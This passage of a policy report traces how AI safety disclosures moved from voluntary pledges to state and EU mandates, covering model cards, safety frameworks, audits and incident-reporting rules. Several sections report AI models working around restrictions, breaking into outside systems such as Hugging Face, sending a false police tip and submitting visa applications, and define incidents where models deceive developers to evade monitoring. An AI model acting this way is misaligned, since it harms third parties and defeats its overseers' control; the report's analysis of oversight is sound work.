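Several conditions often occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. For example, food processors wanted a single rule because states had already acted, and British ministers had both a ready standard and the power to use it. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, more than twice the number of mandates in the sample. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts* (Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, 2021) uses a method designed to find combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome, with data representing 20 countries. A similar study of disclosure would need many more cases, including failed bills.

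Kingdon's theory is particularly hard to test, because once a law has passed, researchers can nearly always identify a problem, a proposal and a willing politician that came before it. Cairney and Jones note that researchers can apply the theory without testing any hypotheses, and cite a review that found most articles using it did so superficially.

The strength of organised advocates may matter more than some of the five conditions. It affects whether local smoking laws spread to higher levels of government, and in Maxwell and colleagues' model it lowers the cost of campaigning. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure rules were more likely to improve after enactment if organised groups used the information. Environmental groups helped extend toxic release reporting, whereas union disclosure stagnated for 40 years because members had few independent groups to act for them. But the histories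 of most of the 20 schemes contain too little about advocates for their strength to be included in the count.

From strongest to weakest, the evidence for each explanation is:

1. **An earlier law elsewhere.** The evidence is strong for copying between American states and much weaker for copying by Congress or other countries.
2. **A disaster or scandal.** Some bills that had stalled passed soon after one, but many disasters lead to a voluntary scheme or to nothing.
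3. **A regulator with existing power.** This removes the need for a new law, but regulators often leave the power unused.
4. **A voluntary standard ready to copy.** Legislators clearly borrow from such standards, but there is little sign that they act sooner because of them.
5. **Large firms asking for one rule.** Nutrition labels support this explanation, and breach notification counts against it.
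6. **Voluntary action that forestalls a law.** The threat of regulation does seem to change firms' behaviour, but no case here clearly shows that voluntary disclosure delayed a mandate.

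## What have AI developers promised to disclose, and have they done it?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have promised to publish safety reports on their most powerful new models and to explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. Most have published both, but some reports came out weeks after the model, and at least one model never had a report. When researchers scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House, the average score was just over 50%. In 2026, six companies also promised outside audits of their safety controls, but did not promise to publish the results.

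### From model cards to safety frameworks

Model cards began as an academic proposal in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, posted in October 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about biased or careless use rather than catastrophe, and wanted every trained model to come with a short document on its intended uses, its test data and its accuracy for different groups of people. One sample card, for a system that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and gender.

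The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. It collects accounts of harm involving AI systems, mostly from news stories that volunteers submit, so an incident that never reaches the press will probably be missing. Developers have no particular role in the database, which makes it more like doctors' reports of drug side effects than company disclosure.

Tests for dangerous capabilities became part of these documents in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card. Outside experts had tried to get the model's help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether an early version could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it could not do so effectively.

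Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models reached defined levels of capability. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limits and the results of safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Other commitments covered outside testing, sharing information with governments, and protecting model weights, the numerical files a thief would need to run the model.

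The pledge applied only to models more powerful than anything already on the market, so a company that released a model slightly weaker than its rival's best would not have to report on it. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. They were describing a change from voluntary to mandatory rules, though they did not promise to support it.

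At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more signed later. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model approached those thresholds. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

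### How researchers scored the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has the longest series of scores. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model. A developer gets one point for each yes.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
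|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed information they had never published. Some of it seems to have been undisclosed earlier only because no one had asked for it.

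The 18-point fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers changed many of the questions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. But companies can still be compared within the 2025 edition, where IBM scored 95 while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. If unravelling worked well in this market, the companies with low scores would have had to disclose more.

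The index covers far more than safety, while *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, looks specifically at the 2023 pledge. It scores all 16 signatories on what each had made public, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, but the average was just over 50 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

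A zero on this rubric means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. The study measures how much of the pledge the public can verify. It doesn't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because it didn't compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed.

Twelve of the 20 signatories to the Seoul pledge had published a framework by late 2025, some of them after the February deadline. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. The pledge called for thresholds, but few companies had said at what level of capability they would stop development.

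These standards are strict, and a low score against nuclear safety practice isn't a broken promise. But the overall results match those in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. The report found "systemic opacity in key areas", and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects the public knew too little about.

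### Late and missing reports

Model cards are most useful when a model comes out, because that is when customers decide whether to use it. In 2025, three of the leading developers released important products without one.

| Product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
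| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

The companies had explanations for some of these cases. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could use it. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it was not a frontier model. This may well have been consistent with the 2023 pledge, which was narrow in scope. xAI had never signed that pledge, although it had signed the Seoul commitments.

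All four cases predate the California and European requirements to publish such documents. They are also the cases that journalists noticed, so they show that companies missed their own standards but not how often this happened.

### Federal testing before release

Sharing models with the government before release was also voluntary from the start. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute early access to their models for testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary scheme open to any developer of a sufficiently capable model. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had called off a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead.

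The scheme is mainly about cybersecurity. An AI model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or help attackers exploit them, so the government wants defenders to have it first. It works in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, develop benchmarks to decide which models qualify. The NSA runs these tests, and they are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).
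2. A developer can submit a qualifying model to the government up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the agencies choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

This sequence follows Roll Call (2026), in which the 30 days end when the trusted partners get access to the model. In other descriptions they end at the public release, which would give the government less time before outsiders first use the model. Goryachev, on a personal website, lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants in a framework that was final by early August.

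The order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing or preclearance system, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes, so a developer can decline to take part and release its model anyway. Developers may still face some pressure to join, because Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* advises them that participation may become an industry norm. Even if every developer took part, the public would learn little, because the results go to agencies that use classified tests.

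### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts that firms will offer voluntary measures under this sort of pressure.

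On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 pledge, were not among the signatories. The text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and takes up about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

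1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess independently whether the controls work.
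4. **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

This kind of independent audit goes beyond the 2023 pledge, in which companies promised outside testing of models but not outside checks on their own controls. But the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company's only control were a weekly review of security logs, an auditor could confirm that the review took place every week and find nothing wrong. Britain's 1844 company law had a similar gap, since it required an audited balance sheet but did not specify what the balance sheet had to contain.

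The four clauses also do not specify which models count as frontier models, who qualifies as independent, or how often audits should happen. They require reports to the board but do not require publication. A company could therefore comply without disclosing anything to customers or the government.

The accord is vague about legislation. Its signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and that they would carry them out regardless, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.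 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also described it as a start, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is also not known what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according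 to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. If members or investors would do business only with companies that had joined, the body's rules would be a private mandate, like the New York Stock Exchange's listing agreements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards such self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

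### Anthropic reports its own models

On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a good example of both the value and the limits of voluntary incident reporting. During tests and staff use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

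In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The public learned of it from Anthropic's report, ten to about 14 weeks after it happened.

A legal deadline might not have made much difference. The deadlines for reporting drug side effects and European data breaches start only when a company learns of the event. If Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of the two months, a similar rule would have allowed nearly all of the delay. To shorten the delay, a law would also have to require companies to monitor what their models do.

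The report had quick political effects. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action, which was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The instruction appears to carry no legal penalty, so it counts as a standing request rather than a mandate.

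The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, whose three subjects include model control and accountability, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. One company's voluntary disclosure has thus contributed to a process that could lead to duties for all AI companies.

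### Is voluntary disclosure good enough?

One argument for leaving disclosure voluntary is that it can happen sooner. OpenAI published the GPT-4 test results on the day it released the model, more than two years before California required anything similar. A mandate usually takes years to apply when an agency has to write the details, whereas the accord gives companies three months to hire an auditor.

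Voluntary formats can also change as the technology does. If a legislature had written the 2019 model card into law, developers might now have to publish error rates by age and gender but nothing about biological weapons.

The third argument is that companies may be more candid when disclosure is voluntary. A company that must file a report under threat of penalty may let its lawyers write it and say as little as possible. Anthropic described embarrassing failures in some detail while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks to investors, so Anthropic's openness may not have been entirely voluntary.

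The record since 2023 weakens all three arguments. Companies can publish quickly, but several delayed publishing when they were in a hurry to release a product. Flexibility let Google and OpenAI decide that a model was too experimental or too ordinary to need a report on release. As for candour, Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. AI developers also lack the immunity that encourages pilots to report their mistakes. Dye's problem applies to incidents as well as test results, since a developer that reports no incidents may simply not have looked for any.

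AI companies have voluntarily developed useful kinds of disclosure, but they don't all publish them for every model. A mandate could narrow that gap, but it would depend on the formats companies have already worked out.

### When each practice began

| Practice | First example | First collective pledge or scheme in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | October 2018 | July 2023 |
| System cards with dangerous-capability tests | March 2023 | July 2023 |
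| Frontier safety frameworks | September 2023 | May 2024, in Seoul |
| Government access before release | By August 2024 | June 2026 |
| Independent audits of safety controls | Not established | September 2026 |
| Incident reports to the federal government | Not established | October 2026 |

The dates in the last column are the ones to compare with the base rate. By those dates, the oldest AI pledge is less than three and a half years old, younger than any of the 20 earlier schemes was when it became mandatory. Model cards are eight years old if counted from the 2018 paper, but for most of that time no group of companies had promised to publish them.

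## Which AI disclosures does the law already require?

California and the European Union already require the leading AI developers to write a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the authorities of certain serious incidents. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027, except that Illinois will not require frameworks until 2028. Illinois will also introduce an annual independent audit that year. Of these four jurisdictions, only the EU requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. California made safety frameworks mandatory 1.4 years after the first collective pledge to publish them, and model reports after 2.2 years. None of the 20 earlier schemes became mandatory so quickly.

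### Who must comply, and what a breach can cost

California's law, SB 53, became the template for the other two states' laws. Its text, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers.

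New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds. New York's law originally used different ones. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed the following March, as close to California's law in many respects.

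The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue.

| Law | Enactment | Application | Who receives reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
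| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | State emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

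A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU, but a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

The state laws also cover smaller developers. A company with revenue of $100 million that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report on it and notify the state of serious incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. Unless another law provides a remedy, the smaller company's duty is unenforceable and so is not a mandate in the sense used here.

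*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act sets out the duties only briefly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the detail, and its safety chapter contains ten commitments. The Code is optional, and a developer can show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). A developer that rejects the Code must still evaluate its models and report serious incidents, but it could argue for different methods and deadlines.

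### Safety frameworks

In California, a large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

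The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

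Unlike the Seoul pledge, SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. This gives the promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider extra safeguards. If both release such a model, the state can penalise the first company but may have no case against the second.

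New York's version is almost identical, though it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. Illinois copies California's list.

The EU's Code gives developers less freedom over what their frameworks contain. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when one of their models will pass the next level. They also commit not to proceed with developing or releasing a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They must complete the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

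The public has a clearer right to read the framework in California than in Europe, where signatories need to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office, however, sees more than California's officials do.

### Model reports

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, so companies that already publish full cards on time have little to change.

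SB 53 would have helped with some of the late and missing reports of 2025, provided the models were above its computing threshold. OpenAI, for example, could no longer decide for itself that a model like GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model, because the law defines frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them.

Google's reason for delay, that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, is harder to rule out. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that a public preview is evaluation. The argument would be weak if anyone could use the preview for ordinary work, but no court appears to have tested it.

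New York and Illinois will require the same reports. Illinois will also require large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies. All three states let developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

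European reports go to the AI Office and are much fuller. Under the Code, a developer must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use these samples to check, for example, whether a model refused a dangerous request or misunderstood it.

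The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, but the developer must still promptly supply its reasons for proceeding. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. As with frameworks, the public may get only a summary.

The states also require large developers to send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a duty that begins at release would not cover that use.

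### Describing a test or having to run one

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, follow that description and summarise the results. It does not prescribe any particular test or a minimum standard of testing. Suppose a developer's framework calls for only one test, a multiple-choice biology quiz. If the developer gives the quiz to each new model and publishes the score, it has followed its framework, even if the quiz shows almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

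Article 55 requires developers to "perform model evaluation" using state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The Code adds that the methods must suit each risk and include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, so a biology quiz alone would probably not be enough.

None of the four laws, not even the EU's, requires a specific test or sets a pass mark for AI. In the EU, developers choose the methods and make the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. A car maker, by contrast, may have to put a vehicle through a crash test that the regulator has defined in advance.

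Requiring developers to test helps with Dye's problem, which is that readers cannot tell a firm with bad results from one that never tested. A developer subject to Article 55 cannot lawfully say that it never tested, and under the Code the AI Office gets the results. Readers in California have a weaker check, since they can only compare a model's transparency report with the developer's framework and ask about any test that the developer promised in the framework but left out of the report.

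### Incident reports

The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

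The deadlines differ more than the definitions do.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it happened |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
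| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The European deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer doesn't have to finish investigating first. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

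The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. These searches could shorten delays like the one over Anthropic's false police tip. The state laws leave the search methods to each developer's framework.

California can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule would not have to require developers to send their reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents that developers had reported. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it copies.

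### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, even though incident reporting is meant to reveal events of this kind.

The first and third categories of incident require death or injury, and the break-in apparently caused neither. The second category fits the conduct well but probably not the harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes, as an example, an unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model, but only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that the models posed a risk of that size and that some smaller harm resulted from it, but the more natural reading is that the catastrophe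 itself must have begun.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the models hid their actions from the company to escape its controls, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to provoke this sort of deception, not tests of hacking skill. But if the models found an open route to the internet and used it, they may not have deceived anyone.

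The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. They would probably have made no difference, because a 72-hour deadline does not apply to an incident outside the definition.

The EU's Code was a much better fit. OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days. The Act applies to companies that put models on the European market. It is less clear how far it applies when the model involved was still unreleased, although the Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission could not enforce the reporting duty until 2 August, so a developer that missed the deadline in July faced no immediate penalty.

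Older breach laws may also have applied, but to Hugging Face, as the victim of the attack. If the intruders obtained Europeans' personal data, for example, the GDPR could have required Hugging Face to notify a regulator. It may therefore have had a clearer duty to report the attack than the company whose models carried it out.

Looking for OpenAI's report can't settle the Californian question, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents.

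### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California requires developers only to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors. In Europe, the Code provides for outside evaluators to test many models but makes external audits of a company's risk management optional.

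From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on the developer's premises and that the auditor take no notes.

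The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and examine the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These rules are stricter than the White House accord, but they share one of its weaknesses, because the developer writes the framework it is audited against. If the framework relies on the biology quiz, the auditor can confirm that the developer used the quiz and recommend better procedures, but the law does not require the developer to adopt them.

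### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, overlaps with part of the European rules. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks and to submit the results to the government. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

China requires many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessments mainly cover issues such as illegal content and training data, and developers do not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. In the United States, by contrast, public safety frameworks became mandatory before government review.

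### Enforcement so far

The EU's duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, though a request does not mean that it suspects a violation. The Commission appears to have imposed no fines by early December.

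The AI Office has many other responsibilities and a fairly small staff. In 2025 it reported having just over 125 employees, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Few people have the expertise to find a weak evaluation in a model report, and the companies the office supervises compete to hire them.

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. No such lawsuit appears to be public after 11 months. Developers may be complying, or officials may still be working out how to read the documents or be settling problems privately. Many defaults on British company returns went unpunished before 1914, so a lack of cases is poor evidence of compliance.

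New York may add to its requirements before it brings any cases. The new office can write regulations and consider further reporting duties, such as sending frameworks directly to the state or supplying more information after an incident.

### Can a developer comply without informing anyone?

Critics of disclosure laws argue that companies can obey them while revealing very little. Lever Brothers' 1914 balance sheet, for example, was lawful but uninformative. SB 53 gives companies plenty of room to do the same, because developers choose their own thresholds, summarise their own results and decide in the first instance what to redact. Stelling and colleagues gave the voluntary frameworks low scores, and SB 53 contains no quality standard that would clearly have made the companies do better.

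*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws such as SB 53, gives the best-developed reply. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they prescribe detailed rules now, they may write bad practices into law, but if they wait until they understand the risks, serious harm may come first. Laws such as SB 53 address this dilemma by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Governments then check the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better rules.

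On this view, even a weak framework is useful. If one developer publishes a detailed testing plan and another publishes two vague pages, legislators can compare them and make the better plan a minimum standard. California's emissions registry similarly worked out methods that later became law.

But the argument depends on someone verifying developers' claims, and California has limited means of doing so. SB 53 does not give officials a general power to inspect a model or require an audit. The law does ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously. These employees may be the best check, since they know which tests the company ran and what it left out.

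Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their report draws on close knowledge of the law, but some of its contributors now have a stake in how it works. One has since joined Anthropic, another moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

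Illinois's audits and the EU's access powers provide more of the verification this approach needs. Neither has produced public results yet, so there is little evidence on whether verification will make developers disclose more or only confirm that they have filled in the required sections.

### How long AI disclosures took to become mandatory

Each period in the table starts with the first collective American pledge or scheme, as in the earlier cases. A zero means the mandate came before any such pledge or scheme.

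| Disclosure | Start | Enactment | Application | Years from start to enactment | Years from start to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, California | May 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Safety frameworks, New York | May 2024 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Safety frameworks, Illinois | May 2024 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Model reports, California | July 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
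| Model reports, New York | July 2023 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Model reports, Illinois | July 2023 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Incident reports, California | No organised scheme | September 2025 | January 2026 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Independent audits, Illinois | No organised scheme | July 2026 | January 2028 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Duty to run capability tests, US states | July 2023 | None | None | 3.4, still running | Not applicable |

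The EU is not in the table because its duties did not come from these pledges. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for rules on the models behind general-purpose AI, a month before the White House commitments. The EU adopted the final law in June 2024, and companies had to comply 14 months later.

The fastest earlier case, California's emissions reporting for large facilities, took four years to become mandatory. In the earlier cases, the central estimate of a scheme's chance of becoming mandatory is 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance is about 5 percent within 1.4 years and 8 percent within 2.2 years. At the upper estimate of 7 percent a year, those chances are 9 and 14 percent. The Californian results are therefore surprising but not extraordinary, especially since any of the 50 states could have acted first.

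The three states' laws are not independent evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. New York replaced its own text with one close to California's, much as other states borrowed from California's breach notification law.

Voluntary practice seems to have made the template easier to write. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some were not reporting enough. New York's text repeats this finding almost word for word. SB 53 also took much of its approach from an expert report that the governor had requested (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Because the statute itself contained the main details, developers had to comply just three months after it passed.

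For incident reports and audits, the legal requirement came first. California required incident reports a year before the White House task force asked companies for them, and Illinois required audits 12 weeks before companies promised them in the accord. Like California's breach notification law, these mandates therefore cannot be added to the base rate.

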